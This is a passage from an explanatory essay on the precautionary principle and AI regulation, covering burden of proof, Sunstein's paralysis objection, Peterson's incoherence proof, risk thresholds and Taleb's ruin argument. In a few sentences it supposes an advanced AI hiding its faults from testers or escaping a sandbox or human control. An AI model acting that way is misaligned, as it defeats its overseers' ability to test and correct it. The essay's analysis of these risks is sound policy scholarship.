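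Even the word "measures" can mean several things. Turner and Hartzell distinguish giving up an activity from making harm less likely, limiting the harm and repairing it afterwards. For AI, these could mean not building a system, testing it, restricting who can use it, and setting up a fund to compensate victims, though the fund would be useless against extinction. Turner and Hartzell also note that the Wingspread statement's main sentence does not specify who should take the precautions or pay for them.

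Some philosophers therefore link the three parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a version by the economist Alan Randall in which the strength of the remedy depends on the strength of the evidence and the seriousness of the threat.

### Weak precaution, strong precaution and the burden of proof

Weak precaution holds that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, and the Rio Declaration is the standard example. Strong precaution bars an activity until someone shows that it is safe. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature came close to this in 1982, stating that activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. The environmentalist David Brower went further in thinking that "all technology should be assumed guilty until proven innocent".

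There are also intermediate versions. Suppose a factory releases a chemical that may harm fish. The legal scholar Richard Stewart's mildest version lets regulators act even though nobody has proved the harm. A stricter version limits the discharge to well below the lowest level at which anyone has observed harm. An even stricter version requires the factory to install the best available filters unless it shows that the risk is negligible. His strictest version bans the discharge until the factory shows that the risk is negligible.

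Critics and supporters usually class the Wingspread statement as a strong version of the principle because it shifts the burden of proof. How strong it is depends on what counts as proof. Suppose tests leave a 20% chance that a food additive causes cancer. If the public must show that it probably does, the additive stays on sale. If the manufacturer must show that the chance is below 5%, the additive is withdrawn, although the evidence is the same. If the manufacturer must show that the chance is zero, no additive could be sold, and nor could any other food held to that standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a misconception that shifting the burden requires absolute certainty. But the Wingspread organisers encouraged this reading when they wrote that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness".

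The burden of proof also affects how much people learn about a product's risks. A company that must show its product is safe has a reason to pay for tests. If it may sell the product until someone proves harm, it has a reason not to look. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, a summary on the European Union's legal website, says European consumers must usually show that a product is dangerous, with exceptions for medicines, pesticides and food additives. For other products, officials may shift the burden case by case, but the Commission refuses to make this a general rule.

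### Rules about decisions, evidence and procedure

Precaution can be a rule about evidence as well as a rule for deciding what to do. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought people should give more weight to "the prophecy of doom" than to "the prophecy of bliss", though he did not say how much more. Under a more modest rule, regulators would prefer false alarms to missed dangers, as emergency room doctors do.

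Caution about evidence can distort an estimate if people apply it repeatedly. The European Commission warns that combining several worst-case assumptions will exaggerate a risk. For example, someone who believes that each of Carlsmith's six premises about AI has a 50% chance should put the risk of catastrophe at 1.6%. If they raise each figure to 60% to be on the safe side, the estimate triples to 4.7%. It would be better to estimate the risk as accurately as possible and be cautious when deciding what to do about it.

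A third kind of rule concerns procedure. The Wingspread statement, for example, requires an open process that considers alternatives. Someone can follow this rule and still decide to go ahead.

### Cost-benefit analysis, maximin and safety factors

People often confuse precaution with other ways of handling risk, such as cost-benefit analysis, which compares expected gains and losses and so needs probabilities. Precaution is meant for cases where nobody has reliable probabilities. The two can still overlap, since the Commission asks for an examination of costs and benefits. Rio's phrase "cost-effective" is a weaker condition, because a measure meets it by achieving its aim cheaply, whether or not the aim is worth the money.

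Maximin is the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, and it requires no probabilities. Suppose one option is worth 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, and another is worth 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first because 6 is more than 5. That choice would be absurd if things were 99% likely to go well, since the expected values would then be about 7 and 15.

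The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions: people can't reliably estimate the probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threat is realistic. Printing fails at least the last condition, so this rule would not have stopped it. For AI, people dispute whether the threat is realistic. The condition about gains is also hard to meet, because a patient whose only hope is a drug that AI might discover cares a great deal about such gains.

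Other rules that don't use probabilities can give the opposite advice. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake that iron acetate might save. In his example, losing the lake has a value of −12, and the harm the iron would do to animals that drink the water has a value of −5. Scientists disagree about what will happen.

| Choice | If iron is the only cure | If the lake recovers anyway | If the lake dies anyway |
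|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, because its worst result is −12, compared with −17 for adding iron. *Minimax regret* compares each result with the best one possible in the same circumstances. Adding iron could turn out at most 5 points worse than the alternative, while doing nothing could turn out 7 points worse, so this rule recommends adding iron. Philosophers have defended each rule as the correct form of precaution. Supporters and opponents of faster AI research could have the same disagreement, since supporters fear missing a cure and opponents fear the worst result.

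An engineer's safety factor is another kind of caution. If the heaviest load a bridge should ever carry is 100 tonnes, an engineer might design it to hold 300. Toxicologists take a dose that seems acceptable in animals and usually divide it by 100 to set a limit for people. The Commission treats this kind of caution as part of the scientific assessment and separates it from the precautionary principle, which politicians use when the data are too poor for such calculations. Developers can't set a limit for AI at a third of the dangerous level, because a safety factor requires something to measure and nobody knows how capable an AI must be before it could escape human control.

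### The proactionary principle

Max More called Joy's plan to give up dangerous research a utopian fantasy, and proposed the *proactionary principle* as the opposite of the precautionary principle. It starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate and places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a technology. Under this rule, they should judge the technology's risks by the available science and not by popular fears, count the benefits the restriction would sacrifice, and choose measures in proportion to the size and probability of the harm.

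Much of this resembles the Commission's version, which also requires proportionality and attention to the downsides of acting. More's main disagreement is with strong precaution, because the two rules lead to opposite decisions when the evidence is inconclusive. His rule protects inventions whose benefits nobody can demonstrate in advance. It also protects slow poisons such as leaded petrol, because the science available when Henderson warned about it could not prove him right.

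### Who appeals to precaution about AI

Bengio writes that if countries and companies could coordinate perfectly, humanity could "just" apply the precautionary principle and avoid any experiment with "a non-trivial risk of constructing uncontrolled AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI at least as good as human experts at almost any mental task. This is strong precaution, but its knowledge condition is fairly demanding because a bare possibility is not enough to stop an experiment. Bengio also weighs costs against benefits. He would accept a somewhat later cure for cancer in return for more safety, and he thinks that publishing the code of 2024's AI systems may have done more good than harm.

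Some of Bengio's shorter statements are easier to attack. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) calls for action because superhuman AI might arrive within a few years and nobody can guarantee control of it. The lack of a guarantee alone would count against every technology, so the case depends on the reasons his longer essay gives for expecting a loss of control.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that general intelligence may be bad for a species' survival, and that developers of AGI should therefore have to show that its risks are manageable. The paper presents this as a rule about the burden of proof, "not an absolute prohibition". But its statement of the precautionary principle is nearly the same as the Rio Declaration's. The paper calls the Rio version the strongest formulation, but it is one of the weakest. That wording does not shift the burden of proof to developers, so the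 paper needs a separate argument for the shift, and offers its evidence about evolution as one.

People who reject the focus on extinction may still want precaution. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published by the AI research group fast.ai, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) denied that avoiding extinction should be a global priority and thought other harms more urgent. They still called for "applying the precautionary principle" and for concrete steps to anticipate risks that had not yet appeared. They did not specify a version of the principle, but the weak version is enough to support the institutions they wanted, which would reduce present harms and prepare society for new ones.

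A precautionary principle can even cover harm to the AI itself. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) discusses a rule that people should take cheap measures to reduce suffering in any AI with a significant probability of being sentient. The paper's objection is that the rule needs a threshold, and nobody can say with confidence whether an AI meets it. Any threshold for extinction risk has the same problem. If a ban applies when the risk exceeds 1%, experts will disagree about whether it applies, because their estimates range from far below 1% to far above it.

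Other critics put the burden of proof on those who would restrict AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs Andreessen's argument with the premise that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. A reader at Human Progress, a website about the benefits of growth and technology, applies this to policies as well as predictions. The reader considers the claim that AI will kill everyone extraordinary, and the proposal to bomb data centres to prevent it even more so. Governments are also bad at predicting the effects of their own policies, the reader adds, so they should not expect to know which research to stop. This is a good argument against choosing whole fields to ban, but a much weaker one against requiring tests, because a government that can't predict the results has more reason to test.

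### The version that the generality objection refutes

The generality objection works best against a rule that the philosopher Martin Peterson has formulated. The rule excludes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some fixed limit. With extinction as the limit, no risk of extinction is acceptable, so the rule excludes even the plough and the printing press. According to the paralysis objection, it also excludes every precaution. Brower's presumption of guilt has similar results if "innocent" means harmless.

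The Wingspread statement is vulnerable to the objection if it is read as requiring proof that a technology is harmless. Fire obviously threatens health, so the statement would have required early humans to take sensible precautions, such as keeping it in a hearth. But if they also had to show that fire was harmless, they could never have lit it. IATP's *The Precautionary Principle*, a 1998 newsletter on an American farm policy institute's website, quotes a participant who expected people to act on "a reasonable suspicion". Under that standard, an absurd worry about extinction would not count against printing, but fire would still be subject to the principle because it is reasonable to worry about burns.

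The objection does not apply to weak versions of the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration would not have stopped fire or printing, and the Commission's conditions would have favoured keeping fire in hearths over banning it. But because weak precaution would have allowed nearly every technology in history, it does not by itself justify a ban on AI. People who want a ban must also show that the danger is serious and that milder measures would not be enough.

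Strong precaution can also meet the objection if it applies narrowly. Nassim Taleb and his colleagues would reserve it for risks of ruin. Governments already presume that a new medicine is unsafe until its maker shows otherwise, and companies still bring dozens to market each year. That rule has allowed progress because a drug company can satisfy it by testing a drug on a few thousand volunteers and stopping if they fall ill. A developer of superintelligence might have no such test, and the same rule would then amount to a permanent ban.

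## Whether the precautionary principle forbids every option

According to the paralysis objection, strong precaution, applied consistently, forbids every option, because refusing to act can also cause serious harm. This goes further than the generality objection, because a rule that condemned every technology but not every ban would still support a ban on AI.

### Risks on both sides of a regulation

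The best-known version of the objection comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he accepts weak precaution, which he thinks no reasonable person could reject. He attacks a stronger rule that requires regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. Regulations can pose such risks too, so the rule forbids them along with the activities they restrict, and Sunstein concludes that it leads "in no direction at all".

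A regulation can do harm by depriving people of something useful. If officials require years of tests before allowing a new drug, they protect patients from its side effects, but other patients may die waiting for it. A regulation can also push people towards a different danger. In 2001 the American government was considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, 10 parts per billion instead of 50. The change would cost more than $200 million a year and save an estimated 5 to 112 lives a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency said that the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, and that their customers then had to dig wells, where the water was even worse.

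The same substance can both harm and protect people. Ozone near the ground can cause illness and death, but some evidence suggests that it also prevents cataracts and skin cancer. A rule against every possible harm would require officials both to remove the ozone and to leave it alone. Safety tests can be dangerous too. *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (Peterson, 2007) begins with a London drug trial in which six healthy volunteers became critically ill.

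Sunstein thinks people overlook these conflicts because they notice only some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than equal gains, remember vivid accidents and tend to think of nature as harmless. They think precaution forbids a nuclear reactor because they are not considering the coal plant that would replace it.

The economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein is attacking a rule that few people hold. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, most versions of the principle cover only severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. For example, Sunstein points out that asbestos substitutes carry their own risks, but this doesn't make them as dangerous as asbestos. His argument defeats a rule that counts every harm equally, but not one that covers only the worst harms and compares them.

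### Catastrophes that cancel each other out

Even if the rule is limited to catastrophes, it still forbids every option if a bare possibility is enough to trigger it. Neil Manson, the philosopher who divided precautionary rules into three parts, calls such a rule the catastrophe principle. His objection, which Turner and Hartzell summarise, copies a reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal advised people to believe in the Christian God because disbelief might bring eternal punishment. But God might instead reward people who follow the evidence and punish those who believe just to be safe. Nobody can rule out either possibility, so the fear of punishment can't settle what to believe. Similarly, AI might end the world, but so might a ban on AI, perhaps by starting a nuclear war over its enforcement.

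A supporter of the catastrophe principle could add that it applies only when the remedy could not itself cause a catastrophe. But nobody can prove that about any remedy, so the principle would never apply.

The risk of catastrophe from AI and the risk of catastrophe from a ban cancel out only if people have no reason to take one more seriously than the other. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* counts the existence of rival religions as one of the two major flaws in Pascal's wager, and argues that the case for concern about AI is different. That is true if people have better evidence that AI would cause a catastrophe than that a ban would.

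Some arguments for regulating AI do rest on little more than the possibility of catastrophe. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, and observe that experts generally agree that this risk is not zero. A badly enforced ban also carries a non-zero risk of catastrophe. But Druzin and colleagues state the precautionary principle much as the Rio Declaration does, as a rule against using uncertainty to postpone prevention. A state can follow this rule by choosing a measure that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe itself, so Manson's objection does little to weaken their argument. The objection would be stronger against anyone who used the same non-zero risk to demand a ban.

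Munthe (2019) describes a related problem in *The Black Hole Challenge*. A possible extinction seems to give people almost unlimited reason to investigate and prepare for it, and therefore to abandon all their other projects. But people can imagine many ways humanity could go extinct, and they can't devote all their time and money to each one.

Requiring more evidence would solve both problems, but Turner and Hartzell warn against requiring too much. If the principle applied only when scientists had good evidence of a threat, it would no longer cover the uncertain cases it was meant for.

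### Experiments that precaution would prevent

The bioethicists Søren Holm and John Harris argued in a 1999 letter to *Nature* that precaution would stifle discovery. They used the example of genetically modified plants. Scientists knew least about the dangers of these plants before anyone had made one, so a strict precautionary rule would have forbidden the first plant. Nobody would then have collected evidence of whether they were dangerous. The same problem would arise at each later stage, because some possible harm would always remain.

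They argue that inventors often can't meet the burden of proof because getting the proof would require doing the forbidden thing. This is true of much useful science. Nobody could have shown that the first anaesthetic was safe without giving it to someone.

Scientists usually solve this problem by starting with small experiments. They can grow a modified plant in a sealed greenhouse and destroy it if something goes wrong, so a sensible rule would allow that experiment even if it forbade planting a whole field. AI developers can also learn a lot from weaker systems, which is a good argument against banning those systems. But people who fear superintelligence think the decisive experiment can't be small, because it requires a system able to take control. If those people are right, Holm and Harris have correctly explained why no developer could prove a superintelligence safe. A ban would then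 be hard to end, but that difficulty would not make the experiment safer.

### Precaution and consistent preferences

Martin Peterson's objection relies on logic instead of examples. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argues that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. He uses "fatal" for any outcome bad enough to call for precaution. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four conditions that, according to Peterson's proof, nobody can satisfy together:

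- *Precaution.* If two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, people should prefer the option that makes such an outcome sufficiently less likely. They may ignore negligible chances.
- *Dominance.* People should not prefer one option to another that turns out at least as well whatever happens.
- *Total order.* People can rank all their options, and anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
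- *Trade-offs.* If a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good one more likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.

The main conflict is between precaution and trade-offs. Suppose one gamble offers a 25% chance each of results worth 10, 5, −5 and −10, and only the −10 result is fatal. Another offers a 15% chance each of 10 and −10, and a 35% chance each of 5 and −5. Both have an expected value of zero, so someone who accepts trade-offs may consider them equally good. But precaution requires preferring the second gamble if cutting the chance of a fatal outcome by ten percentage points is enough to matter.

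Boyer-Kassem thinks supporters of precaution can reject the trade-offs condition, because their basic idea is that no ordinary benefit can make up for some outcomes. He also thinks Peterson describes precaution incorrectly by comparing only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. In his example, a nuclear plant is leaking and a repair team can use either of two methods. Suppose the first would kill the team in one situation, which has a 10% chance of arising, and the second would kill them in any of five situations with a 6% chance each. Peterson's condition compares 10% with 6% and favours the second method, although it is three times as likely to kill the team. Finally, Boyer-Kassem objects that the proof applies only when people can list everything that might happen, which nobody could have done for CFCs before scientists discovered their effect on the ozone layer.

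Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, stood by these objections after Peterson replied. Later work has strengthened Peterson's case. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proved a similar result from fewer and weaker conditions. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends Peterson's results to cases where people lack probabilities or can't measure all values on one scale.

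Supporters of precaution can still escape the contradiction by refusing all trade-offs. But then no benefit could justify even the smallest increase in the risk of extinction, and the plough would be unacceptable again. Most defenders of the principle therefore accept some trade-offs, so they need a way to decide which risks are small enough.

### Catastrophe with AI and without it

AI is a particularly hard case for strong precaution because people can describe a catastrophe that might follow from building it and another that might follow from refusing to. An AI might escape human control and kill everyone. But a world without advanced AI might have no defence against an engineered pathogen or fail to prevent a nuclear war. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, applies Sunstein's objection to this choice. It cites AI's contributions to vaccine development and its success in predicting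 how proteins fold, and concludes that nobody can yet judge whether AI's harms would be worse than losing its benefits.

The table shows the choice in a simplified form.

| Choice | If AI would escape control | If AI would be safe and only AI could prevent another catastrophe | If AI would be safe and there is no other catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build it | Extinction | Survival with AI's benefits | Survival with AI's benefits |
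| Don't build it | Survival without AI's benefits | Extinction | Survival without AI's benefits |

Maximin can't decide between these options because the worst result of each is extinction. Minimax regret slightly favours building AI, because people who wrongly refuse it lose its benefits as well as their lives. Neither rule takes into account how likely each situation is, and people who fear AI think it is much more likely to cause extinction than to prevent it. Advanced AI might also cause the other catastrophe, for example by helping someone design the pathogen.

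### Ignoring tiny risks

The simplest way to repair the principle is to add a *de minimis* threshold, a probability below which people ignore a risk. A threshold of one in a million would exclude the far-fetched dangers of ploughs and printing, so the principle would no longer forbid all technology. It would also exclude the far-fetched dangers of banning AI. The threshold would barely weaken the case for concern about AI, because few of the people who make that case think the risk is so small. They would only have to give up the argument that any risk of extinction is too much.

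The threshold causes trouble when people can divide a large risk into many small ones. In one of the two forms Stefánsson examines, people ignore small differences in risk between options. Suppose they ignore any difference below 0.1 percentage points, and a company plans 100 AI models, each more useful than the last and each adding 0.05 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Every model seems better than the one before, because the extra risk is too small to count. But the last model carries a 5% risk, so people who compare it directly with building nothing should prefer to build nothing, which makes their preferences circular.

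In the other form, people ignore any individual risk below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1%, and 50 laboratories each propose a project with a 0.05% risk. A regulator who considers the projects one at a time should approve them all, but one who considers them together should refuse, because the combined risk is about 2.5%. Stefánsson points out that officials could avoid this problem only by evaluating together every policy and product they will ever consider, which is impossible.

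A partial solution is to limit the total risk from one kind of activity. Regulators do this with radiation by limiting a worker's total dose for the year. A similar limit for AI would prevent companies from making a large risk acceptable by spreading it over many models, but regulators would need a way to estimate how much risk each model adds. Extending the limit to all technology would also bring back the generality objection, because enough tiny risks would eventually reach the limit, and the next invention would be unacceptable however useful it was.

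### Realistic threats and little to lose

Stephen Gardiner's conditions for using maximin include that the threat is realistic and that people have little to lose by being cautious. The first condition, which keeps maximin from forbidding printing, could also settle the choice about AI. If extinction for lack of AI is unrealistic, maximin recommends not building it. If only extinction caused by AI is unrealistic, maximin recommends building it. If both are realistic, no option guarantees an acceptable outcome, so Gardiner's rule does not apply.

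Gardiner does not explain how to tell which threats are realistic. One approach, from the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, is to suppose that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then look for ways this could fail to happen. Scientists might be unable to make AI that powerful, or people might ban the research. If people do build it, the AI's goals might make it harmless, or its makers might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, welcomes this approach as a better way to classify the ways humanity might survive.

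The same test could apply to a world without advanced AI. Such a world might survive an engineered pandemic by making vaccines, isolating the sick or closing the borders of remote islands. People have used all these measures before, though never against a pathogen designed to kill everyone. Nobody has had to disable a superintelligence. This is a reason to consider AI a more realistic cause of extinction than an engineered pandemic, but only if AI could become powerful enough to cause it.

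The case for restricting AI is weakest on the condition that people have little to lose by taking precautions. Gardiner's everyday example of precaution is buying insurance, which usually costs much less than the loss it covers. People could lose far more from a ban on superintelligence if it prevented cures for cancer and other diseases. Supporters of a ban can't easily dismiss this loss, because many of them expect safe superintelligence to bring enormous benefits.

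One reply is that people can get most of those benefits without AGI. Keep The Future Human, a website that opposes building AGI for now, argues that AI tools can provide almost everything people want. If this is true, a ban on AGI would sacrifice few benefits, and people could also use the tools to defend themselves against pandemics. However, the claim is a prediction about what AI tools will be able to do. If some diseases can be cured only with more general systems, a ban would deny a cure to people who have those diseases.

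Another reply reinterprets the condition. The economist Jonathan Aldred takes it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. On this reading, a ban could satisfy the condition even if it delayed a cure for cancer, because no cure could make up for everyone's death. But this reading brings back the refusal to make trade-offs, so it needs a threshold to avoid ruling out the plough. It also gives people an equally strong reason to build AI if only AI could prevent extinction from another cause.

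A better reply for supporters of restriction is to propose something that sacrifices less than a permanent ban. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably restrain AI a good deal, despite the downsides of delay. It makes an especially strong case for "building the brakes", which means preparing to restrain AI if stronger evidence emerges that safety requires it. People who admit that survival might require restraint, but reject any preparation for it, are in effect planning to die if it does. Preparing for a pause gives up few of AI's benefits, so it comes much closer to meeting Gardiner's condition than a ban does.

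### Holding the remedy to the same test

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel requires a precaution to be proportional, by which he means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the rule that recommends it does not also forbid it. It is efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions. Steel does not require that people have little to lose.

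Boyer-Kassem quotes a version of the principle from Steel's book under which people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which it can lead to a catastrophe. This version would not have stopped printing, because nobody could describe such a mechanism for a printing press. It also answers Sunstein and Manson, since it rules out any remedy that could itself lead to a catastrophe through such a mechanism.

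Whether a ban on AI would pass Steel's test depends on how governments would enforce it. If one nuclear power enforced a ban by bombing another's data centres, the other might retaliate, so there is a plausible mechanism by which that kind of ban could lead to catastrophe. A ban that relied on inspections and trade controls would have a better chance of passing. Supporters could also raise the standard of evidence until the danger from enforcement no longer met it, but they would then have to show that the danger from AI still met it. Under the test, they cannot rely on a speculative story about AI while dismissing equally speculative stories about a ban. Critics who predict that a ban would lead to disaster must also apply the same standard to both dangers.

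Testing passes much more easily, because nobody has described a plausible way for properly contained tests to end the world. It also has smaller drawbacks than a ban, so Steel's efficiency requirement favours it if both would prevent the catastrophe. But testing would not be an adequate precaution if advanced AI could hide its faults from testers.

Some philosophers deny that the two catastrophes count equally. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that a government's duty not to harm people is stronger than its duty to benefit them. On this view, allowing an AI that kills people would be worse than delaying one that could have cured them. But it isn't obvious which choice does the harm. A government that allows AI only permits what companies build, whereas it imposes a ban itself, so a patient who dies because the ban delayed a cure could also say that the government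 had harmed him.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein proposes a narrower rule, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, for cases where people can't assign a probability to a catastrophe. They should give special weight to avoiding the worst outcome, but should also consider the downsides of doing so and any new dangers it would create. This is similar to how people think about catastrophe when they buy insurance. Sunstein observed in a 2003 article that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble loses only $19.80 on average.

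Ethics Unwrapped quotes Sunstein's account of the hardest cases, in which an activity has significant benefits, its worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can specify the probability. AI is such a case. Sunstein's principle would not have stopped fire or printing, and it supports spending more on AI safety than the expected losses alone would justify. But it does not automatically support a ban, because the lost benefits and the dangers of enforcement also count.

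Precautions that require little sacrifice largely avoid the problem that acting and not acting could both lead to catastrophe. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* discusses a similar dilemma, since there are risks both in treating an AI as sentient and in not doing so. The measures of this kind that it examines would reduce the risk of ignoring a sentient AI's suffering, without adding much to the risk of making sacrifices for an AI that feels nothing.

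Kaivanto (2025) applies weak precaution to AI and describes a range of cases in which regulators should wait and monitor. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product under supervision while it and the regulator learn more about the likely harms. They can then change the product, the business model or the rules before the risk becomes unacceptable. This would let developers collect the kind of evidence that Holm and Harris feared precaution would block. However, a sandbox is safe only for testing systems that can't escape from it.

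## Irreversible loss and how much risk is worth taking

Strong precaution would be much easier to defend if people reserved it for ruin, a loss that allows no recovery. A gambler who loses all his money, unlike one who loses half, can't place another bet to win it back. Even the worst failures of most inventions would leave plenty of people to learn from them, so a rule limited to ruin wouldn't restrict those inventions. Such a rule would answer the generality objection, as long as it singles out only a few technologies.

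### Precaution for spreading harm

The best-known rule of this kind comes from *The Precautionary Principle* (Taleb, Read, Douady and colleagues, 2014). It proposes that if people suspect an action could severely harm the public at large, nobody should take it until scientists are nearly certain that it is safe. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to act. The rule applies only to harm that could spread through a whole system and destroy it for good. For everything else, the paper recommends weighing costs and benefits as usual.

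Harm can stay local, as when a bridge collapses and kills the people on it, or spread from place to place, as a disease does. Scientists can often tell from how the parts of a system are connected whether harm could spread, even when they can't predict what would go wrong.

Taleb and colleagues also distinguish thin-tailed risks from fat-tailed ones. If a quantity has thin tails, no single case can change the total much. No single day, for example, could account for 99% of a year's heart attacks. If it has fat tails, one case can outweigh a vast number of others, as one person can be richer than the poorest two billion. Past records are a poor guide to fat-tailed risks because the event that matters most may not have happened yet. Before the financial crash of 2008, investors took reassurance from two decades of stable economic data while banks grew so dependent on one another that a few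 failures could bring down the rest. Taleb and colleagues call for strong precaution only where harm both spreads and has fat tails.

In those cases, Taleb and colleagues consider even a tiny risk of ruin unacceptable, because people who survive it once will take it again. If each exposure carries a probability *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* independent exposures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of ruin is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 10,000, the chance of ruin is about 1% after 100 exposures, 10% after 1,000, 63% after 10,000 and 99% after 50,000. As with Bostrom's urn of inventions, eventual ruin is not certain if people reduce the risk per exposure quickly enough.

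Taleb and colleagues think ignorance strengthens the case for caution. They argue that someone who distrusts climate models should want stricter climate policy, because the models could overestimate or underestimate the harm, and only an underestimate could be ruinous. Cowen, by contrast, treats ignorance of AI's long-run effects as a reason to stop arguing and go ahead with it.

### Why GM crops but not reactors

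A reactor accident can do great damage, but Taleb and colleagues class it as local. Scientists have studied radiation thoroughly, and a meltdown at one plant does not spread to plants in other countries. Governments can therefore weigh the risks and benefits of each reactor. Taleb and colleagues would call for strong precaution only if the world used so much nuclear power that the harm might no longer be local.

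They would severely restrict genetically modified (GM) crops. These plants can cross with wild relatives, and nobody can then separate the altered genes from the rest. By 2014, GM varieties made up almost 90% of American corn and 94% of American soybeans. Corn goes into so many processed foods that a hidden fault could affect nearly everyone who eats them. Farmers have altered plants by selective breeding for thousands of years, but the changes were slow and a harmful variety usually died out locally. An engineered variety can cover much of a continent within a few years.

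The rule gives sensible results for many older technologies. Even the largest forest fires have been small compared with the planet, and one steam engine exploding doesn't set off the others. Its results are harder to accept for technologies that connect people or reach everyone. Ocean-going ships carried diseases between continents, a clear case of spreading, fat-tailed harm. Smallpox vaccination used a live virus, and doctors eventually took it to every country where the disease survived. If they had first needed near-certainty that it could never cause a worldwide disaster, they might not have eradicated smallpox, which killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century.

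AI meets both conditions more clearly than corn does. Companies run copies of the same software on huge numbers of machines, so one fault can appear on all of them at once. The worst failure might also do more damage than all the others combined. However, the rule also requires a reasonable suspicion that the harm could amount to ruin, which critics of the case for concern dispute.

### The trouble with an infinite loss

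Taleb and colleagues treat ruin as an infinite loss because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can outweigh even the smallest chance of it. Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle therefore applies to their rule too. A ban on GM crops could also contribute to ruin, for instance if only an engineered crop could have resisted some future plant disease.

Taleb and colleagues answer that some risks are so small that people can treat them as zero. They argue that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, so one more is no cause for worry. That works for nature, but no invention has such a long record. A better answer would be to treat human extinction as an enormous but finite loss rather than an infinite one, since humanity would not have lasted forever anyway. A small enough chance of extinction would then be negligible, and people could choose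 whichever option carries less risk of ruin. But they would need estimates of those risks, and Taleb and colleagues designed their rule for cases where nobody has reliable ones.

Many biologists also reject the claim that GM crops could cause ruin. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no good evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Corn can barely survive without farmers, so it is unlikely to overrun the wild. Conventional breeders have also made abrupt genetic changes, using radiation to create thousands of new varieties. Taleb and colleagues could reply that a lack of observed harm proves little about a fat-tailed risk. Their criticism of farmers' reliance on a single variety is stronger. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American corn crop because most of the plants shared one genetic weakness.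 But conventional breeders had introduced that weakness, and farmers recovered within a year or so by planting other seed.

Avoiding a technology can also do great harm. Scientists engineered golden rice to supply vitamin A, and the World Health Organization has estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, about half of whom die within 12 months. Taleb and colleagues reply that governments could add the vitamin to ordinary food, and that hunger has more to do with bad policy than with a shortage of crops. They compare the argument from famine to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. But Russian roulette kills one player in six, so the comparison assumes a substantial danger. If the real risk from golden rice is one in a trillion, preventing the children's blindness matters much more.

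### Why nobody should bet everything

Alexander argues against risking ruin by comparing technology to gambling. In Astral Codex Ten, he imagines someone with $1,000 who can bet on a coin flip once a day at even odds and guesses correctly 75% of the time. Each dollar staked becomes $1.50 on average, so betting everything every time gives the highest average result, about $7,600 after five bets. That average comes entirely from the 24% chance (0.75⁵) of winning all five bets, and the other 76% of the time the gambler ends up with nothing.

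The *Kelly criterion*, named after the physicist John Kelly, gives the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. If the gambler stakes a fraction *f* of his money, a win multiplies his total by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. With a probability *p* of winning, the long-run growth rate is *p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*). This is highest when *p* ÷ (1 + *f*) equals (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 2*p* − 1.

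For a gambler who wins 75% of the time, the best stake is therefore half his money. At that stake, the most likely result of five bets is four wins and one loss, which turn $1,000 into about $2,530. Even five losses would leave him about $31. But if he keeps staking more than about 84%, he will almost certainly end up with next to nothing, although each bet is in his favour.

Alexander concludes that people should often bet on science and technology but almost never stake everything. He imagines a world that tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well or badly. In that world, a handful of people die in accidents, and everyone else lives in safety and abundance. If the world instead tries ten technologies like AI with the same odds, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of unimaginable abundance, and otherwise everyone dies.

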